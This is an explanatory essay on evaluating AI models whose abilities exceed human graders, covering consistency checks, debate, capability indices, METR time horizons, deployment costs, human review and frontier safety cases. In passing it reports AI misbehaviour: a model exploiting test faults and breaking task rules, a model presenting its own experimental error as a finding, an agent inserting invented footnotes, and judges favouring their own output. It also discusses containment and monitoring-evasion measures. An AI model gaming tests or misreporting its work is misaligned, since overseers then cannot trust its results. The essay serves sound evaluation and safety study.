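|---|---|---|
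| Will the bill pass? Will it fail to pass? | The probabilities add up to 100% | 70% and 50% |
| Will it pass by June? By December? | The later date can't be less likely | 40% and 30% |
| Will it pass? Will it pass and survive a court challenge? | Both together can't be likelier than one | 35% and 45% |

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the idea to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A leading chess engine gave opposite verdicts on positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that a sports record would improve and then worsen over the years, but a record can't worsen. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers had added a crime to the defendant's criminal history. People could show that the chess engine had made mistakes even though it was far stronger than any person.

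The share of contradictions gives a minimum error rate. If a model contradicts itself on 18% of paired yes-or-no questions, at least 9% of its answers are wrong, because each contradiction contains exactly one wrong answer. A model that is wrong 10% of the time, with independent errors, would contradict itself on 18% of pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But the true error rate may be much higher than the minimum, because a model that answers both questions wrong in half of the pairs and both right in the rest would never contradict itself. Consistency checks can therefore show that a model is unreliable, but passing them doesn't show that it is right. Testers have to ask the paired questions in separate conversations, or the model may adjust its second answer to fit the first.

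### Critique and debate

A grader who can't find an error unaided may recognise it when someone points it out. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of computer code. It caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated flawless. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the model caught about as many real bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer false ones.

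In a debate, two models defend different answers to the same question, and a judge who knows less than either of them picks the more convincing case. The hope is that a lie will be hard to defend because the opponent can expose it. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters could read a story and quote from it, but the judges couldn't see the story. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%.

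These judges lacked information more than ability, and a verified quotation from the story could answer the question. Someone judging a model's new physics theory may have all the same facts and still be unable to follow the reasoning. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate did not consistently outperform letting the judge answer directly on tasks where the judges, who were weaker models, could see everything the debaters saw. Debate therefore looks most useful where a short, checkable fact decides the question.

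Critics also have to make different mistakes from the model they check. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time, and a critic catches every error except those it would make itself. If the critic is also wrong 10% of the time, but its errors are independent of the model's, 1% of the answers will be wrong and go unnoticed. If the critic shares half of the model's errors, that rises to 5%. Adding more critics that miss the same errors wouldn't help.

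Different models share many errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. If this pattern has continued, models may become worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes as they improve.

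Models used as judges may favour their own work. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 could often tell their own summaries from those written by others. Training models to recognise their own writing better increased their preference for it. Hiding the models' names isn't enough to prevent this, since a judge can still recognise its own style.

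More recent evidence is mixed. IMProofBench uses the same ChatGPT model that OpenAI entered in First Proof, but when it gets stuck it can consult a "council" that includes Claude and Gemini. It solved about two more problems than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at considerable extra cost, but a difference of two problems out of ten could be luck. In November 2026, the testing organization METR found that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models are therefore least reliable as judges on some of the work where people most need help.

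### Head-to-head ratings

Competition removes the need for a grader altogether when the rules decide who wins. The Elo system, which comes from chess, gives each player a rating *R* and predicts that A will beat B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400)),

ignoring draws. A lead of 400 points means winning 91% of games. If A leads B by 400 points and B leads C by 400, the formula predicts that A will beat C 99% of the time. A chain of comparisons like this can extend far beyond the best human player. As Manheim notes, ratings of this kind show that chess programs took about another decade after IBM's Deep Blue to pull far ahead of the top grandmasters.

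Ratings compare players only with one another, so if every player in the pool has the same weakness, none of them will expose it. A single rating per player also can't describe a pool in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Ratings don't work for the many tasks that have no winner.

Chatbot Arena, a public ranking that began in 2023, uses votes instead. A visitor asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes produce chess-style ratings, but the judges are still people, who may prefer a persuasive wrong answer. The system works reasonably well for taste and style, where people's preferences are what matter, but much less well for a proof or a medical diagnosis.

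Developers can also exploit luck by testing many variants of a model, because the highest of many ratings is partly due to chance, like the top score in a large group of raters. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena before it released Llama 4.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Researchers can get around the saturation of single benchmarks by joining many of them into one longer scale. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) does this. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the underlying method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

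1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* sets how sharply scores rise with capability. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, and it applies to whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

For example, let *a* be 1. An old model scores 88% on an easy benchmark and 12% on a hard one, so the hard one is 4 units more difficult. A new model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, which makes it 2 units more capable than the old one. The formula predicts that it would score 98% on the easy benchmark, even if nobody tests it there. When models master the hard benchmark too, a still harder one can extend the scale, as long as some models have taken both.

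The calculation uses no human scores, so the scale isn't capped at human ability. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Scores for individual fields differ more. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167, so a two-point overall lead is weak evidence of which model is better for a particular job.

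Epoch AI later switched to a Bayesian version of the method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, explains that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. The Bayesian version can't fix flaws in the benchmarks. Wrong answer keys and contamination still affect the scores it uses, and the index barely covers skills that developers rarely test. A high score on the index also doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither of the two models at the top of the index met Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

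### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced a measure based on hours of human work, which, unlike index points, have an everyday meaning. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually takes much less time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires people with an average of about five years' experience to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

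P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. With a *β* of 0.6, which is only an illustration, the curve gives these predictions:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 41 seconds | 99% |
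| 28 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 8% |

A model's average success rate can hide large differences between tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time is evidently not the only thing that makes a task hard for a model. In First Proof, an AI system solved a problem about random processes that had taken its contributors four to five weeks, but no system made substantial progress on a geometry problem that had taken its contributor about a third of the working time in two weeks.

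The first row of the table also shows why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many very short tasks with almost no faults. METR (2026) notes that if 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

### Human times for very long tasks

Time horizons avoid a ceiling on scores, but they still depend on how long people take to complete the tasks. METR measures a task's length by the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, which gives very slow attempts less weight than an ordinary average would. Times of 1, 2 and 8 hours, for example, have a geometric mean of 2.5 hours and an ordinary average of 3.7. METR excludes failed attempts, so a task that nine out of ten people fail counts as a one-hour task if the tenth finishes in an hour.

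In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons under different assumptions. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally doesn't change their growth rate. The trend is therefore much more trustworthy than any single horizon, unless the error grows with task length, as it might if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people.

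Comparisons with human success rates are even more fragile. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* uses a different definition of a model's horizon, evidently the task length at which the model's success curve crosses people's. The figure in the title is more than 800,000 years. In the discussion, the post's author concedes that Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes if better-motivated people could do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. The two curves are nearly parallel, so small changes in the data can move the crossing point a long way, and this definition isn't much use until the human data improve.

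Long tasks are also scarce. By January 2026, METR (2026) reported having relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, researchers have to guess its horizon, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

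Measuring longer tasks properly would be very expensive. Timing three people on a one-month task takes at least three months of skilled labour, and more if some of them fail. METR (2026) already relied on estimated times for some of its roughly 230 tasks. Its November update, presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks estimated to take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on the new collection, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The two figures fit the earlier data fairly well. At that rate, growing from 12 hours to 40 takes about six months (1.7 doublings), and Claude Opus 4.6 came out about seven months before GPT-6 Astra.

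The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can be much harder to achieve at some task lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in time horizons may have come from models passing through the 2-to-30-minute range.

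Cheating also makes models harder to evaluate. METR (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored runs in which the model exploited faults in the test or broke the task's rules. METR detected more such runs for this model than for any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting these runs as successes rewards cheating, but counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly.

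Time horizons of months or years may not have a clear meaning. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most projects of that length involve other people. A model with a three-year horizon might be able to replace an employee who gets regular feedback from a manager, or one who works alone, and METR has no tasks for distinguishing these cases.

Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the time-horizon measure already exaggerates what models do at work. At 80% success, Naam found that benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times longer than figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam estimated the benchmark horizons from ECI scores, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. But a large gap is plausible, since METR itself says that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs and that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic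 test scores it.

### Choosing a method

Each method replaces the human grader with something else, and the best choice depends on what an evaluator can check.

| Kind of task | Most suitable method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems and precisely specified software | Machine-checked proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Searches for an object that is easy to test | Open problems with a checking program | How close an unsuccessful model came |
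| Research arguments with no formal version | Blind review by several specialists | Errors that specialists overlook |
| Forecasts and judgments with no known answer | Consistency checks | Errors that the model makes every time |
| Long documents or code with hidden faults | Critique or debate, using models from several developers | Errors that the critics share |
| Games and other contests with clear rules | Head-to-head ratings | Weaknesses that all the players have |
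| Diagnoses and predictions with later outcomes | Follow-up of what happened | Results of advice that nobody took |
| Comparisons of models over several years | Epoch Capabilities Index | Skills that few benchmarks cover |
| Self-contained software projects | Time horizon | Teamwork, and tasks too long to time people on |

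## What scores above human level mean for deployment

A company that wants a model to take over a person's task needs to know what mistakes cost as well as how often they happen. The expected cost of doing a task once is

*e* × *L* + *r*,

where *e* is the error rate, *L* is the average cost of an error, and *r* is the running cost, meaning wages for a person or computing for a model. Replacing the person pays only if the total is lower for the model.

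For instance, a clerk who gets 5% of insurance claims wrong, at $100 per error, costs the insurer $5 per claim in errors. A model that gets 2% wrong, at $400 per error, costs it $8. The model would beat the clerk on any benchmark made from these claims, but it is the worse choice unless running it costs at least $3 less per claim than the clerk's wages. It probably does, since a clerk who spends ten minutes on a claim earns more than $3 in that time. If each of the model's errors cost $4,000, however, its errors would cost an average of $80 per claim, more than the insurer could save on wages.

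A model's errors can do more harm than a person's. Where a claims clerk might ask a colleague about a claim they don't understand, a model may write a fluent wrong answer that nobody questions for months. A model that misreads a rule can also affect every claim the company handles, rather than the few hundred that one clerk would process. But the clerk's errors can be worse if they are lost payments and the model's are mostly bad formatting. Most benchmarks count every wrong answer equally, so their scores don't show whose errors do more harm.

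Running costs matter most for cheap tasks that a company does very often. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, reading a 2,000-token customer message and writing a 300-token reply would cost 2.8 cents. If a weaker model could do the same task for 0.8 cents, with an error rate of 1.5% instead of 1.3%, Fable 5.2 would be worth the extra 2 cents only if an error cost more than $10.

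According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic recommends the smaller Opus 5.5 for most tasks and the still smaller Haiku 5.5 for simple work such as sorting and routing. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks can't justify paying for Fable 5.2. They built their benchmark around fields such as chip design and finance, where they expect the strongest models to be most valuable.

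The rule is hard to apply when errors are rare but disastrous. If an error costs $1 million, one error in 100,000 tasks adds $10 to the average cost of a task. After *n* trials without an error, a tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 error-free trials. A perfect score on a 1,000-question benchmark is still consistent with an error rate of about 0.3%, which would add $3,000 per task.

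### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

OpenAI's GDPval compares models with professionals on the same work tasks from a range of occupations. According to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, other experts graded the results without knowing which were the AI's, taking about an hour per question. The professionals won narrowly at first, mainly because the models formatted their work badly or didn't follow the instructions exactly. GPT-5.2 later matched the experts, but Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) notes that AI's economic effects remained muted.

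The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole freelance projects. When the index launched, Scale AI reported that the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard a client would accept. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below a professional standard and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed. The 2.5% figure is now out of date, and Mowshowitz describes Fable 5.2's improvement on the index as large and important.

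In a more informal test in February 2026, Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from the organization's own work: rebuilding a web page that runs a complex economic model, writing a newsletter article from supplied data, and moving a finished article from a Google document to two websites. The agents produced nothing that Ho considered good enough to use. After about forty comments, Claude Opus 4.5's article still had so many small faults that Ho would rather have started again.

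The third task also showed why the consequences of an error matter. An agent had filled the article with invented footnotes when its cursor stopped over the publish button. One click would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe a larger version of the test from October. They gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results against a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% means that Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

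This doesn't mean that the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, since they may have met the easier requirements. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised each piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

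In November, Hong reported results for six models, including two newer ones. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also rated their own output above better human work, so they are less likely to fix these faults if asked to check their own work.

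GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a customer who used that index to choose between them would have missed a 17-point difference on this work. The tests cover only one small research organization, though, and an employer with less strict standards for charts and prose might have accepted some of the work that Epoch AI rejected.

### Why usefulness can jump

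A steady improvement in quality can have little practical effect for a long time and then a large one. For example, an employee might take four hours to write a report that has to meet 20 requirements. Checking a model's draft might take an hour, plus half an hour to fix each missed requirement.

| Requirements met | Hours of checking and fixing | Hours saved |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 82% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
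| 100%, but someone still checks | 1 | 3 |
| 100%, and nobody needs to check | 0 | 4 |

At 65%, the employee would do better to write the report alone, but at 82% the model's draft saves over an hour. The biggest change comes when the model is so reliable that nobody has to check its work, because a company could then order a thousand reports without being limited by how many hours people have.

Fable 5.1 is already reliable enough at making basic charts that Epoch AI partly automates the task. The model produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, which is enough because anyone can spot a bad chart at a glance and ask for another. Hong and colleagues removed the task from the evaluation because of this success rate. Removing it makes the models look a little less useful than they are, since the average covers only what they still can't do.

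Automating a task is also different from automating a job. If a model takes over work that fills 40% of an employee's week, the employee can do at most about 1.7 times as much (1 / 0.6), because the other 60% still takes as long as before. Epoch AI gives the example of preparing for a podcast. If a model came up with better questions than the host, the host would still have to ask good follow-ups during the conversation.

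### People working with a model that beats them

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. This average result contradicts the assumption, common in companies' deployment plans, that people and AI together will do better than either alone.

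Much depended on who was better to begin with. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to hurt when the AI was better. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who are good at a task can probably tell when to trust the AI's advice, but people who are barely better than chance, as they were with the hotel reviews, can't, so they often make the result worse when they overrule the AI. Combinations of people and AI also did better at creating something, such as a text or an image, than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creating something.

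The experiments date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested systems much weaker than today's. Comparing people who use AI with the better of people alone and AI alone is also a stricter test than some employers need. A hospital that isn't allowed to let AI act alone has to choose between doctors with AI and doctors without it, and on that comparison the average result favoured using AI.

A strong model can also fail to help because its users don't give it the information it needs. *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 1,298 people in Britain read descriptions of medical problems and decided what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. When the three models in the trial received the descriptions directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer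 than 34.5% of cases, no better than a control group who could rely on whatever they would normally use at home.

When tested alone, the models were given the whole case, as they would be on a benchmark. In the conversations, people often left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right suggestion when a model offered several. The models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, and one that asked better questions would probably have helped more. But a higher score on written cases wouldn't have shown whether it helped people more in conversation.

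Software developers have had similar trouble. METR ran a trial in 2025 in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well and could use AI tools on a randomly chosen subset. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. METR's later data pointed towards a speed-up, but by then many developers didn't want to do tasks without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult. Even so, people are probably poor judges of how much AI helps them.

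How people use the model also affects the quality of their work. In a 2024 experiment on writing advertisements, Chen and Chan found that novices came closer to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts. When the model wrote the first draft, experts did worse, apparently because they stuck too closely to it.

Another way to combine the two is to have a person and a model answer separately, accept the answers on which they agree, and send the rest to someone else. Woelfle and colleagues (2024) tried this with checklists for judging the quality of medical studies, and the accepted answers were 89% to 96% accurate on two of the three checklists. If a person and a model each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, independently of each other, they agree on 82% of the questions, and only 1.2% of the agreed answers are wrong. Someone else has to settle the other 18%, and the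 error rate among agreed answers rises if the person and the model tend to make the same mistakes.

By late 2026, people often contribute by noticing what a model's work is missing. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously difficult literature course taught by the poet W. H. Auden. Mollick found no major errors and thought the work would have taken people months. But the first version was joyless, the next was childish, and the interpretations of the poems didn't draw on what Auden had written about them. Fable 5.2 fixed each problem within minutes once it was pointed out, but Mollick had to find all of them. This is one user's experience, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that models tend to stay with their first attempts.

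Results like these are the main argument for testing people and AI together. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) call such tests "centaur evaluations", after the name for chess teams of a human and a computer. A simple version would give real software bugs to developers alone, to a model alone, and to developers with the model. Testers could compare the quality and speed of the fixes. They could also record how often developers accepted bad suggestions or rejected good ones, and whether the developers could still fix bugs without help afterwards.

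Supporters of joint tests also argue that benchmarks steer research, so tests that reward models for beating people encourage companies to build replacements for workers. Whether that is bad depends on one's view of what AI is for, and a better test won't settle that question. The practical objections to joint tests are that they are slow and expensive, and that their results depend on how skilled the participants are at using AI. It makes sense to screen models with ordinary benchmarks and save joint tests for systems that people are going to use. If a system will run without human help, the score it gets working alone is the right measure.

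### What a weaker reviewer adds

Many organizations keep a person in charge of approving a model's work, even when the model is better at the task. If the model's error rate is *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly changes a share *f* of its correct answers, the error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 3% of the correct answers.

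| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.4% |
| 2% | 3.9% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% |

This reviewer greatly helps the worst model but makes the best model's error rate six times higher. Review stops helping once the model's error rate falls below *f* / (*c* + *f*), here 5.7%. A review process that helped last year can therefore do harm after a model upgrade, even if the reviewer works the same way as before.

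Real reviewers may do worse than this as models improve. If 0.5% of a model's answers are wrong, a reviewer sees 199 good answers for every bad one, which makes it hard to stay alert. The remaining errors will also probably be harder to spot, as with the AI-written proofs that skimmed over the hardest step.

Review can still be worthwhile when some errors are much more expensive than others. Suppose the model with a 2% error rate approves payments, and each wrong approval costs $10,000, while holding up a correct payment costs $10. A reviewer who can only hold payments, and who holds half of the wrong ones and 3% of the correct ones, saves about $100 per payment and adds about 30 cents in delay costs. For this kind of work, it is better to let reviewers stop the model than substitute their own answer.

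A weaker reviewer may also know something the model doesn't, such as that a patient has a severe allergy missing from the file. People and models make different kinds of mistakes, so a person who is worse overall may still be better at some parts of the job, such as counting things in pictures, which leading models struggled with on *Humanity's First Exam*. Some organizations also want a reviewer so that a person is answerable for each decision, but a reviewer who approves everything adds little beyond formal accountability.

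Utah is testing what happens when physicians review fewer of an AI system's decisions. On 5 October 2026, the state began a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article in Becker's Hospital Review. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients before it takes effect. For the next 400 patients, physicians review the decisions afterwards, and then they check only a weekly sample.

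Limiting the system to acne limits the harm its errors can do. It can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, so a bad choice will usually cause irritation or waste a few weeks. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, but a doctor had originally chosen those medicines for the patient.

The early stages can catch common faults but not rare ones. If physicians find nothing wrong in the first 100 cases, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 clean cases, the limit falls to about 0.6%. The weekly sample is weaker. If it contained 20 prescriptions and 1% of all prescriptions were wrong, physicians would find an error in only about 18% of weeks and would need more than five weeks, on average, to find the first. That delay is probably acceptable for acne cream but much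 too long for blood thinners.

The pilot's rules are also based on the number of patients, which doesn't measure quality. How much the public learns from the pilot will depend on whether Utah publishes how often the physicians disagreed with the AI, and what it does if they disagree often.

### Tying safeguards to human experts

Some errors and misuses are so harmful that developers set capability thresholds rather than leave deployment decisions entirely to customers. These thresholds are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection, and many of them compare the model with people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release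 the model.

For AI research, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. One sign of the Critical level is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. For biology, the High level depends on how much a model would help a novice make a known biological weapon. Measuring that help requires comparing people with and without the model, so neither a model's score nor an expert's is enough to determine the level.

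OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September 2026 that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released the model, but reaching the Critical level meant the release required stronger safeguards.

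Developers originally relied on tests that could rule out a danger. Building a biological weapon requires, among other things, solving problems that come up in the laboratory. A model that can't answer questions about such problems is unlikely to be much help, so a low score is reassuring. A high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous, because an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

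Models have since surpassed human scores on many of these tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, released in 2025, expert virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It had not established that the model posed the level of risk that required them, but it could no longer clearly rule that out.

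A developer learns almost nothing about whether a model is dangerous from a saturated test, which nearly every model passes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a dangerous model would certainly pass. If only 20% of harmless models pass, a pass raises the chance of danger to 36%. If 95% of harmless models pass, it rises only to 10.5%. A failure would still rule out danger, but only 5% of harmless models would fail.

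In safety testing, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high. A weak harness or a single attempt might make a dangerous model seem safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to avoid underestimating models among the features that developers' policies share. An average over single attempts is a fair measure for a company choosing an assistant, but a safety tester should measure what the model can do with the best tools and many attempts, since an attacker may need only one success.

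Not every test of dangerous ability is saturated. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that leading models tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The best result achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement, although the models ran experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This gives some reassurance about AI systems improving themselves without people, but the comparison covers a single invention, and the results date from October. Kinniment and colleagues warned in November that abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

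### Measures that don't use a human baseline

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Developers would agree not to pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Developers can measure loss without questions, an answer key or human raters, and it can keep falling long after exam scores reach 100%.

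Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where Kaplan is chief science officer. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks to using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, sets them out:

1. Loss doesn't register improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.
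2. Developers can change the figure by adjusting how they train the model or how they format the test.
3. A limit on loss could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

The summary also gives the approximate losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
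|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has by far the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have delayed GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3. These figures are good evidence for the first drawback but weaker evidence for the third, because they don't show how developers would behave under a limit.

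Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the companies' losses fall but not how low they are. Anthropic wants to use several measures together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. An index of overall capability still depends on flawed benchmarks, but a developer would find it harder to keep several different measures low than to keep one low.

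Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on the share of the company's research done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A model's benchmark scores wouldn't reveal any of this. If AI does most of a company's research and people can review only a little of it, the company has a problem whether or not the AI outscores its researchers.

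### Safety cases

If tests can no longer show that a model is incapable of harm, a developer has to show that its safeguards would prevent the harm. A safety case, already used in aviation and nuclear power, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of argument: that a system is unable to cause a disaster, that outside controls would stop it, and that it would behave well even if it could do harm. Scores above human level undermine the first kind, but developers can still make the other two.

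OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for three stages:

| Stage | Main safeguards |
|---|---|
| Research | Keep models in sealed test environments with no live internet access |
| Use by OpenAI's staff | Test whether the model behaves as intended, and monitor it closely |
| Release | Protect against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale |

During research, OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must also pass a review before it moves to the next stage. None of these safeguards depends on whether the model beats people on a benchmark.

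OpenAI calls the general approach defence in depth. Its benefit depends on whether the layers fail independently. Three layers that each stop 90% of harmful actions would let through one in 1,000 if their failures were independent. But if 2% of harmful actions use a trick that defeats all three, at least 20 in 1,000 get through, and improving each layer against ordinary attacks hardly helps. Independence is hard to establish for a model that is better than its designers at finding such tricks.

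OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It concedes that full safety cases are still an aspiration, and that the documents are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants because each new level of ability brings unplanned behaviour. An aircraft engineer can test a part until it breaks and expect the next one to behave the same way, but a new model may fail in ways that its predecessor didn't.

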